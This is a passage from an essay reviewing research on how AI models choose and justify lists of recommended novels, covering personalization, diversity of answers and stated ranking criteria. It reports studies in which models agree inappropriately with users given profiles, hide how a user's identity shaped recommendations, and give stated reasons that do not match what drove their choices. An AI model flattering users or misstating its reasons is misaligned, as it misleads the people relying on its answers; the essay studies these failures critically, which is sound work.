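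In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular fictional user and meant to invite agreement, and varied what came before each message. They counted agreement only when the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said.

| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
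|---|---|
| A paragraph describing this user | +7.0 |
| The same paragraph, then a long scientific conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation revealing a user's personality, with no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A paragraph describing a different user | Little change |
| A long scientific conversation alone | −1.5 |

The first and fourth rows differ only in whose profile was used, so the increase came from the match rather than from simply having a profile. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can largely avoid the effect.

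*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with real conversations. In the study, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and measured how often each model failed to suggest that the person was at fault. A memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

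The researchers suggest that profiles may have had a much larger effect partly because they came with an instruction to personalize. They also found that unrelated conversations, with no information about the student, made some models more agreeable. Some apparent flattery of familiar users may therefore be a general effect of long conversations, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction.

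### What drops out of view

Personalization can also reduce what a user gets to see. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured this with 100 open-ended requests for advice and 50 invented users:

1. They pooled the suggestions that models made to all the users, which gave about 20 options per request.
2. For each user, they marked the options that would be useful to that person.
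3. They calculated the share of those useful options that a model's reply included, with and without a profile and memories of past chats.

| Model | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 40% | 46% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 37% | 54% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 50% | 53% | 49% |

The generic reply was more useful than the tailored one, even though "useful" here means useful to that particular user. Which options disappeared also varied with the user's gender, age and physical health.

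There are two reasons to doubt the size of the drop. First, the measure doesn't penalise useless suggestions, so a long generic answer can outscore a short, well-chosen one. This wouldn't happen with a list of exactly ten novels, because each title chosen to match the profile would replace another. Second, a separate statistical analysis in the same paper puts the average effect of a profile at only 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points if it uses the same scale.

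Asking a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information helped a little. GPT-5.4 mini went from including 39% of the useful options to 45%, but it included 87% when it had no personal information.

In a second example, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six current models a remembered preference for certain news outlets. When the preference was for left-leaning outlets, the share of answers that cited one rose by 48 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and by 12 for Claude Opus 5.5, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. A user who asked for those outlets may be pleased, but the figures don't show how many other sources the preferred ones replaced.

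Critics of recommendation systems warn that, over time, people can end up in a filter bubble, seeing mainly what matches their existing tastes. Neither experiment followed users over time, but a simple example shows how a bubble could form without anyone wanting one. Suppose a reader enjoys historical novels and science fiction equally, and the AI model's memory contains one of each. Every month the model recommends one novel, choosing each kind with a probability equal to its share of the remembered books. The reader enjoys every recommendation, and the model adds it to its memory.

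This process is called Pólya's urn. The share of historical novels eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. One reader in five ends up with more than 90% of their recommendations from a single kind, even though all of them like both kinds equally. As in the Music Lab experiment, early chance differences persist, and such a reader's memory file will look like solid evidence of a strong preference.

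### Tastes that change

An accurate memory of a user's interests can go out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests in records of what people engaged with online. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded and 8% were newly growing. A model would therefore be wrong to forget everything after a month or to treat every old interest as permanent. The 77% may overstate how stable people's tastes are, since online services tend to show people more of what they have already clicked on.

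People rarely tell a chatbot that their tastes have changed. A reader who loved fantasy at nineteen but has lost interest by twenty-six simply starts asking about other books. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore separates established preferences from uncertain and revised ones. A model could apply an established preference, ask the user about an uncertain one and drop a revised one.

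Some errors don't require an inference. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated memory although the current conversation contains the correct information. If a user writes "I'm tired of fantasy, what are the best novels?", a model that makes this error would rely on a memory that the user likes fantasy and list Tolkien first. When a memory conflicts with the current conversation, the model should follow the conversation, because it is clearer and more recent.

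### Privacy, disclosure and limits

A list of novels can reveal personal details from a user's past conversations. Someone who once discussed a divorce with a chatbot may not want five novels about failed marriages to appear while a colleague is looking at the screen. Models can also infer details that users never stated. In the two-week study, most students rated the models' guesses about their personality and politics as somewhat or very accurate, although the models declined to guess about politics more often than about personality.

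Users often can't tell that this has happened. Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots obscured how a user's identity influenced their recommendations, even when the user asked. *Remembered as Brief* found that stored preferences could remove important information from answers without any sign to the user. When models remembered that a user liked short answers, they were also more likely to pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. If the question is about the best novels, a model might first cut the sentence that says what "best" means.

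In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed limiting personalization in three layers. Governments would set restrictions that nobody could remove, companies could add their own, and users could adapt a model freely within those bounds. The proposal deals well with a user who wants a model tailored to spread hatred, but it offers much less guidance on the thriller-loving lecturer, whose list would break no law or company policy.

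Later proposals come closer to that case. Wang and colleagues call for selective use of personal information, clear disclosure, a way to opt out, deletion of memories, and safeguards against demographic stereotypes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or withholding them when a task may require the model to disagree with the user.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to add to a list of novels. The model can write "I leaned towards historical fiction because you enjoyed *Wolf Hall*" in one line, and the user can reply that the list is for someone else. Disclosure works only if the stated reason is the real one. It is also a rough test of whether the model should have used a clue, since few developers would want their model to write "I chose these because your name sounds Korean".

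## Deliberate breadth as the default

A model that tailors its list to one reader can leave out books that reader would have enjoyed. The breadth default is meant to avoid this by spreading the ten places over a range of novels, and it requires no information about the user. But a list can be varied in one way and not in another.

### Variety within an answer and between answers

Suppose critics think equally highly of 100 novels, ten from each of ten literary traditions, and a million people ask a model for the ten best. The model could fill the ten places in several ways:

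| How the model chooses | Traditions in each list | Novels that reach at least some users |
|---|---|---|
| The same novel from each tradition every time | 10 | 10 |
| All ten novels from one tradition, picked at random | 1 | 100 |
| One novel from each tradition, picked at random | 10 | 100 |

If the model always lists the same ten novels, each from a different tradition, every user gets within-answer breadth. But there is no across-answer variety, and no user sees the 90 other novels that are equally good. If the model instead picks one tradition at random each time, its answers vary, but each covers only that tradition. Dhingra draws the same distinction and reports that current models tend to favour answers that combine several perspectives, at the expense of variation between answers.

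Breadth within an answer helps the person asking, who can see the range and choose from it. Variety across answers mainly benefits authors and people who share what they have read, and someone who asks only once can't notice it. Kirsten and colleagues give the example of students who each ask a model to write about a famous physicist and all get essays on Einstein. The class then learns about only one physicist, even if every essay is accurate.

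Both sorts of variety differ from representing groups of people. Kirsten and colleagues use the term "epistemic diversity" for the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. In their example, three groups each know several different things, and a system that passes on one item from each group represents all three but leaves out most of what they know. Similarly, a list of novels by writers from ten countries could consist of ten realist family sagas, while ten French novels could range from *Dangerous Liaisons*, told through letters, to Georges Perec's *A Void*, written without the letter e.

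### How much of the range models cover

To measure epistemic diversity, Kirsten and colleagues compare A, the set of all valid answers to a question, with A′, the set of answers a model gives. Coverage is the share of A that appears in A′. They call coverage narrow when |A ∩ A′|, the number of valid answers the model gives, is below a threshold τ. They don't fix τ, because setting it very high would encourage irrelevant answers and setting it very low would let a model pass even if it always gave the same answer.

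Their grid of question types shows when to expect variety:

| | Finite set of valid answers | Infinite set of valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Well specified** | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" | "Write a poem about AI" |
| **Underspecified** | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |

The novels question is underspecified and has a finite set of answers. Such questions seem to be common. Of 500 short English questions that people had asked ChatGPT, GPT-4o labelled more than three quarters as underspecified and about three quarters as having more than one valid answer.

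In their main experiment, Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, about well-known people in six professions. They made six kinds of request, such as for a name, a short biography or a poem, and sent each one 100 times to every model. That gave 6,000 responses per profession, which they compared with Wikipedia's lists:

| Profession | People on Wikipedia's list | Different people the models named | Coverage |
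|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

The 6% figure for physicists understates how well the models did. The requests were for *well-known* physicists, and most people could name only a few of the 1,077 on the list. If 150 of them count as well known, the 70 that the models named are nearly half. Kirsten and colleagues argue that true coverage must be even lower because Wikipedia's lists are incomplete, but that assumes everyone on the lists is a valid answer.

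The repetition is harder to excuse. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles on a physicist. None of the ten models named the film composers John Williams or Hans Zimmer, who are surely well known. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models kept returning Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose less probable words, did not help much. It changed how Gemini 3 wrote about a chemist, but the chemist was still Lavoisier.

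Asking for alternatives worked much better. The researchers compared four ways of getting ten responses to each of the 36 requests:

| How the researchers asked | Different valid names from each model | Different valid names from all ten models |
|---|---|---|
| The same request ten times, in separate chats | 30–85 | 227 |
| Ten separate chats, each excluding the names already given | 102–150 | 275 |
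| One chat, with nine follow-ups asking for a different person | 113–159 | 511 |
| One request for ten different responses | 90–126 | 345 |

Ten ordinary responses to a single request contained 2.9 different valid names on average, compared to 7.8 with exclusions and 8.2 with follow-ups. The combined total rose so little with exclusions because different models named many of the same less famous people. Follow-up questions led the models to name different people from one another.

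Asking for the ten best novels is most like asking for ten responses at once. It already forces some breadth, because the model has to name ten different books, but the greater risk is that everyone who asks gets the same ten.

Pushing a model for more names also produces bad ones. Across 100 rounds of exclusions, 22% added no new name, usually because the model repeated a name it had been told to avoid. About 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small model, were invalid for the profession, and it once offered Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Gemini 3 failed to add a name in only 5% of rounds and averaged 88 valid names per request. So a strong model can offer much more variety than it normally does without making many mistakes, at least on subjects as well documented as these.

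### Choosing books for readers with different tastes

A model that knows 100 good novels still has to choose which ten to list. Search engines have a similar problem with ambiguous queries. Someone who searches for "Flash" may want Adobe's Flash player, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in England. If 60% of people want the software, a page of ten results divided proportionally would have six about it. The official Adobe site would satisfy most of those people, so the other five would add little.

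Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, therefore choose results to maximise the chance that a user finds at least one useful. Their method requires two numbers for a query q:

- **P(c | q)**, the probability that a user who types q wants category c.
- **V(d | q, c)**, the probability that item d satisfies a user who wants category c.

The probability that a list S satisfies a user is then:

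P(S | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) × [1 − Π_{d∈S} (1 − V(d | q, c))]

The term 1 − V is the chance that one item disappoints the user. Multiplying these terms gives the chance that every item does. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one item satisfies the user, and the sum weights each category by the share of users who want it.

Suppose 60% of the people who ask for the best novels want classics, 25% want science fiction and 15% want crime. Each book has a probability of 0.5 of satisfying a reader who wants its category, and no chance with anyone else. With three places:

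| List | Calculation | Readers satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Three classics | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³) | 52.5% |
| One of each | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 | 50% |
| Two classics, one science fiction | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) + 0.25 × 0.5 | **57.5%** |

Including every category gives the worst result of the three. A model can find the best list by repeatedly adding the book that would satisfy the most readers who are still unsatisfied:

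1. A classic would satisfy 30% of all readers, a science fiction novel 12.5% and a crime novel 7.5%. The model adds a classic.
2. Half of the classics readers are still unsatisfied, so a second classic would satisfy another 15%. That still beats science fiction, and the model adds it.
3. A third classic would add only 7.5%, so the model adds a science fiction novel for 12.5%.
4. A third classic and a first crime novel would now add 7.5% each. The model adds both, in either order.

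The resulting list has three classics, one science fiction novel and one crime novel. It satisfies 72.5% of readers, the most that any list of five can.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this method gives the best list of any given length when each item belongs to one category. Novels often belong to several, as *Crime and Punishment* does. Finding the best list is then NP-hard, which means no known fast method always finds it. The step-by-step method still achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

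Breadth matters more in a longer list. Ten classics would satisfy just under 60% of readers, since they offer nothing to the other 40%. The best lists of ten satisfy 91%. One has five classics, three science fiction novels and two crime novels, and the other has four classics and three of each of the other genres. Dividing the ten places in proportion to the readers, with six classics, would still satisfy about 89%. Proportional division is wasteful when one result satisfies nearly everyone, as the Adobe site does, but in this example it does almost as well as the best lists.

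The best mixture also depends on how reliably a book pleases its readers. If a book has a 0.9 probability of pleasing a reader who wants its kind, instead of 0.5, the best list of three has one book of each kind and satisfies 90% of readers. If the probability is 0.1, three classics are best, because most readers who want classics will dislike the first two. Rosenbusch and Korthals found that a book's average rating is a poor predictor of whether one reader will enjoy it, which suggests that the probability may be fairly low for novels.

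Some of the method's assumptions fit novels badly. It counts a reader as satisfied by one good book, although someone who plans to read all ten would want more. It also treats a reader's reactions to two classics as independent, but a reader who disliked one is probably less likely to enjoy the next, so extra classics are worth less than the formula implies and a broader list would be better. The method also requires an estimate of how many people want each category. A search engine can get this from users' clicks, but a model might have to rely on training text that overrepresents some readers' tastes.

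Agrawal and colleagues report that their method scored better than three commercial search engines. They used measures they had adapted to reward diversity, which gave their method an advantage.

### Representing minority tastes

Maximising the share of satisfied readers can still leave a minority with nothing they want. If crime novels pleased only 5% of the readers who wanted them, the method above would fill all ten places with classics and science fiction. Under proportional representation, a large enough group should get something it wants, even if another book in that place would satisfy slightly more readers.

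*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, applies this idea to rankings of AI models. The comparison website LMArena, also called Arena, gives each model a single score, chosen to best explain users' votes. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. The scores follow the majority and put a, b and c on top, so users in the minority who try the top three will get the models they like least.

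The votes can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population in which every pair of models gets the same percentages, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The scores are identical, although nobody in that population is left out.

Their remedy is a condition called local stability. A list of k items is locally stable if, for every item left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that item to everything on the list. The list a, b, c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f fixes this, since everyone's favourite is then on the list.

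In the novels example, suppose all the science fiction readers share a favourite novel that they prefer to every classic, and the crime readers have a favourite of their own. Science fiction readers are 25% of the total, so a locally stable list must include a book for them once it has five places. Crime readers, at 15%, must have one once the list has seven. If the classics readers all have the same favourite, a list of ten needs only one classic to meet the condition, not six.

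With local stability, nobody has to decide in advance what the groups are. But it requires information about which books readers prefer to which others, and few people have read enough of the same novels to compare them all. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for a chosen list of k items, their method keeps the share of users who prefer any one excluded item below roughly 16/k. For a list of ten, that limit is 160%, so it rules nothing out. In experiments based on LMArena data, the method did much better than the guarantee, while the standard scores sometimes violated local stability.

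### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

If different companies' models gave different lists, the public as a whole would see more novels than users of any one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that models are too alike for this to help much. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and had many models answer a sample of them 50 times each.

To compare two answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On 79% of questions, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. The 50 most similar answers to a question, taken from a pool of 25 models, came from about eight models on average.

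In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute the similarity scores but object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to different questions, which naturally have almost nothing in common. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas.

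| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same question, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| To the same question, whatever the ideas | Not given | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. There is still a real effect, because answers to the same question score above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as answers that express different ideas.

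The reanalysis also found that "two clusters" was a poor description of the metaphors. Of the 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared, 90% compared time to a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied. But time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example made models seem more repetitive than they usually are.

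The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be one if every model had distinct answers and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

Neither study compared models with people, who have called time a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supply a comparison from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarity was:

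- **0.857** between answers from the same model
- **0.750** between answers from different models
- **0.657** between answers from different people

In the fairest comparison, between different models and different people, the models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst. In the other languages too, models that translated into the language better tended to give less varied answers, though the study can't show that greater skill was the cause.

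Three human answers per prompt is a small sample, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues found that cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the results for a single model, but they did not repeat the check for different models. They also tested no commercial models and no South Asian languages, so the results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would answer in Hindi.

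The three studies suggest that models' answers are more alike than people's, though by less than the original baseline implied. It is unclear how far this applies to lists of novels. Two numbered lists that share no titles could still score as highly similar because both consist of famous novels and short descriptions, so counting shared titles would be more informative.

### Prompts that raise variety

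Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to train models differently to get more varied answers. They had tried min-p sampling, a way of selecting words that its inventors say increases variety, but most answers remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence that other methods that don't change training would also fail.

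The researchers tested an easier method, rewording the request. Fifteen models wrote metaphors on 12 topics, 50 times for each wording. One version added the word "creative". Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The table compares the plain request with the poet and "something else" versions. The first two rows give only the poet version, which did best on them.

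| Measure | Plain request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, average for one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Answers that used the most common idea, among those with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Answers with no clear idea | 20% | 39–45% |

Effective rank is roughly the number of independent ways the answers' embeddings vary. It rose a lot, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the increase in the number of ideas could easily be due to chance, so some of the extra variety may be in vocabulary and style.

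Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors. The share of answers in which the labelling model found no clear idea roughly doubled. That is a reason to suspect some loss of quality, though startling metaphors may also be harder to label.

Telling a model to avoid whatever other models would say works for metaphors but could harm a list of novels, because the model would have to leave out *Don Quixote* and *Middlemarch*, however good they are. Asking for novels that experienced critics admire, from several languages and periods, would make each list more varied without penalising famous books, but different users might still get the same ten.

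### Tokens, categories and weaker books

Critics of breadth often suspect tokenism, in which a model includes a book only because of where its author comes from. If a model always fills its African place with *Things Fall Apart*, one Nigerian novel stands for a continent, and readers may assume that other African books aren't worth naming. This resembles the averaging that Kerche and colleagues describe. Agrawal's method partly answers the criticism, because a book has to satisfy readers to be included, whatever its label. A developer can also check whether the model can defend the choice without mentioning the author's country. Variety across answers also helps, because if some users get *Season of Migration to the North* or Tsitsi Dangarembga's *Nervous Conditions* instead, no single book has to represent the continent.

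The choice of categories is harder to defend. A model could divide novels by language, century, genre or form, and the choice can change the list even when readers' tastes stay the same. Suppose the 60% who want classics consist of three groups of 20%, who each enjoy only English, French or Russian classics. If the model treats these groups as separate categories, science fiction takes first place, because its 25% is now the largest single group, and classics get six places in a list of ten instead of four or five. Local stability avoids this problem because it works from readers' preferences between books, but where that information is missing, somebody has to choose the categories.

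Breadth might also let weaker books displace better ones, but the formula limits this. In the list of five, the crime novel keeps its place only if it satisfies more than about 42% of the readers who want crime. Below that, a second science fiction novel would satisfy more people. A stricter rule is to decide first which novels are good enough and use breadth only to choose among them. If Chang is right that many great novels are on a par, this rule does not lower the list's quality, because none of the novels left out is better than the ones included. The list should then be unnumbered and have a heading such as "Ten outstanding novels of different kinds".

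Finally, a varied list can be hard to use because it gives the reader more unfamiliar things to compare than other lists of the same length. Someone who has read only recent English novels may not know how to choose between *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Pedro Páramo*, and may end up reading neither. A short description of each book would help, as would listing the books in the order Agrawal's method adds them. The first three titles in the example are two classics and a science fiction novel, and no other three books would serve the group as a whole better. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a short, standard answer is often the right one and see most value in breadth when people want to learn, compare or explore. A person who needs one good novel for tomorrow's train may be better off with *Pride and Prejudice* than with a varied list of ten.

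## Stating the criteria as the default

Under the stated-criteria default, the reply includes the reasons for the model's choices, so a reader who finds *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Pedro Páramo* in the same list can see why both are there. A model can combine this default with any of the others by stating that the list is popular, personal or deliberately varied.

### Four ways to state a standard

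The shortest way is to name the standard in a phrase:

> Critics admire these ten novels for their prose: *Madame Bovary*, *Moby-Dick*, *In Search of Lost Time*, *Ulysses*, *To the Lighthouse*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Lolita*, *Blood Meridian*, *Beloved*, and *Austerlitz*.

A phrase stating the criteria takes a second to read. It suits casual questions, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user can easily ask for another list.

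A model can also show how much each criterion counted:

> I gave influence 50% of the weight, craft 30% and enjoyment 20%: 1. *Don Quixote*, 2. *Madame Bovary*, 3. *War and Peace*, 4. *In Search of Lost Time*, 5. *Ulysses*, 6. *Crime and Punishment*, 7. *Middlemarch*, 8. *Emma*, 9. *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, 10. *Moby-Dick*.

Weights suit a choice that someone may have to defend, such as a syllabus or a library's purchases. They are meaningful only if the model scored every novel on a common scale and added up the results. Otherwise the ranking is a guess, and the percentages wrongly suggest that the model calculated it.

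Conditional answers give a few titles for each of several standards:

> If you value influence, good choices include *Don Quixote*, *Madame Bovary* and *Ulysses*. For craft, they include *Emma*, *The Good Soldier* and *Pale Fire*. If you mainly want to enjoy yourself, they include *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Jane Eyre*, *Rebecca* and *Lonesome Dove*.

This works well when two or three standards are plausible and lead to clearly different books. The model also doesn't have to guess which standard the user has in mind.

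Finally, the model can ask first:

> Do you want the novels that changed literature most, the best written, or the ones you're most likely to enjoy?

Asking makes sense when a wrong guess is expensive, as when a teacher is about to order thirty copies. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, reproduces an OpenAI instruction that a model should usually attempt an answer unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, the request is completely unclear, or the task is too hard without more information.

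A little algebra shows where the line falls. Let p be the chance that the model guesses the user's standard, c the cost to the user of answering a question, and L the harm that a wrong list does before the user corrects it. Asking costs every user c. Answering at once and naming the standard costs nothing when the guess is right, and L + c when it is wrong. Asking is therefore better when:

c < (1 − p)(L + c), so L > c × p / (1 − p).

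If the model guesses right 80% of the time, asking is worthwhile only when a wrong list does more than four times as much harm as a question. For the novels question that harm is small, because a list chosen for influence still contains good books for someone who cares about craft. But the calculation assumes that users notice the stated standard and correct it when it is wrong. If they don't, asking becomes more attractive.

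### The argument and its premises

The case for stating the criteria has three premises:

1. The ranking depends on a standard.
2. The user cannot see that standard in a bare list of titles.
3. A user who sees the standard can reject it or ask for a different one.

If all three are true, a bare list deprives users of a choice that one extra phrase would give them.

The three-novel weighting example supports the first premise, although a novel that loses on every criterion ranks last however the criteria are weighted. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (Motger, Franch and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from models' own lists. The researchers asked ten models to recommend 20 phone apps for tasks such as making photo collages, and to state their ranking criteria. They merged similar answers into 16 criteria, including price, privacy and user ratings,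 then repeated the requests, naming one criterion each time.

The lists were compared using rank-biased overlap, which is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists, and gives the top places more weight. Lists made with a named criterion had an average overlap of 0.59 with lists from the plain request. When the criterion was security and privacy, the average was 0.45, and five models put the messaging app Threema in their top five for keeping up with friends, although none of them had previously listed it in their top 20.

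The second premise has exceptions, because a well-read user can sometimes infer the criteria from the titles. If *Finnegans Wake* comes first, for example, the user can rule out readability. But a list that starts with *Don Quixote* could be based on influence, fame or the number of translations, and the people who most need a list have usually read the fewest of the books on it, which makes the criteria harder for them to infer.

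The third premise requires the statement to be true, the user to read it, and a new standard to produce a suitable new list. The app study gives mixed support for the last requirement. Naming a criterion changed the lists, but for 14 of the 16 criteria it reduced agreement between models. For security and privacy, the overlap between models fell from 0.47 to 0.34. Agreement stayed about the same only for popularity and user engagement.

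Motger and colleagues conclude that models agree on plain requests because they all tend to name popular apps, rather than from shared knowledge of what makes an app good. If the same is true of novels, a user who asks for "craft" instead of "influence" will get a different list, but not necessarily a well-founded one. The most accurate label for a model's unprompted list might also be "novels that people often mention", even if the model would describe them as the best written.

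### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026) measured how often this happens in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

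The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each AI model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose novel X beats novel Y by two levels on craft and one on enjoyment, and the estimated weights are 0.4 for craft and 1.0 for enjoyment. Craft contributes 0.8 and enjoyment 1.0, so enjoyment was the main reason for choosing X, and an explanation that gave craft as the main reason would be wrong.

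The stated attribute matched the estimated one 61% of the time, with rates from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy. Some mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, which predicted the AI models' choices correctly only 80% of the time. The stated reasons weren't random, though. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the AI models almost never named it.

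Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided part of this problem by giving models new preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary buyers, each with random weights for five attributes. One buyer might care a lot about a flat's ceiling height and dislike natural light. The training examples never stated the weights, so the models could not just repeat them. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from their choices.

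For choices that relied on the models' existing preferences, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. After the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.7. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.8. Both models are old, but the improvement suggests developers can train models to describe their standards more accurately.

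The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a true explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then had to predict the first one's judgment of a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

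(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women swapped places.

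None of these studies involved novels, which don't come with a table of attributes. The studies suggest that a stated reason is informative but often incomplete, and that better wording won't necessarily fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but that some prompts made explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

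Choosing the standard before the novels could help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, points out that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. This is a problem for researchers who want to observe the original decision, but it helps the stated-criteria default, because a standard chosen first can shape the list. The criterion-swap test can check whether it did.

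A model can also make a claim about the books instead of about itself. "I chose these for their influence" describes a process that the user can't inspect, but a literary historian can check the claim "These novels had a great influence on later writers." The second claim is safer, but it can mislead even when it's true, because the model might have picked the novels for their fame and overlooked less famous ones that had more influence.

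### Two experiments with clarifying questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect of an assistant asking users questions before answering. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a dinner for friends. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one correct reply and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, a buyer needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant suggested an installation that would take two weeks.

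| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Replies for which participants requested a change to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

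The questions caused little annoyance. Only 17% of the people who answered them agreed that answering took extra effort, and 91% agreed that the questions were relevant. The benefit of asking is probably smaller in practice, because the assistant chose at random between two possible preferences when it didn't ask, and a real model can often guess better than that.

People also checked the replies less after answering questions. Someone who asks for ten short novels for a book club and answers a question about genre might therefore overlook a 700-page book in the right genre. People accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere.

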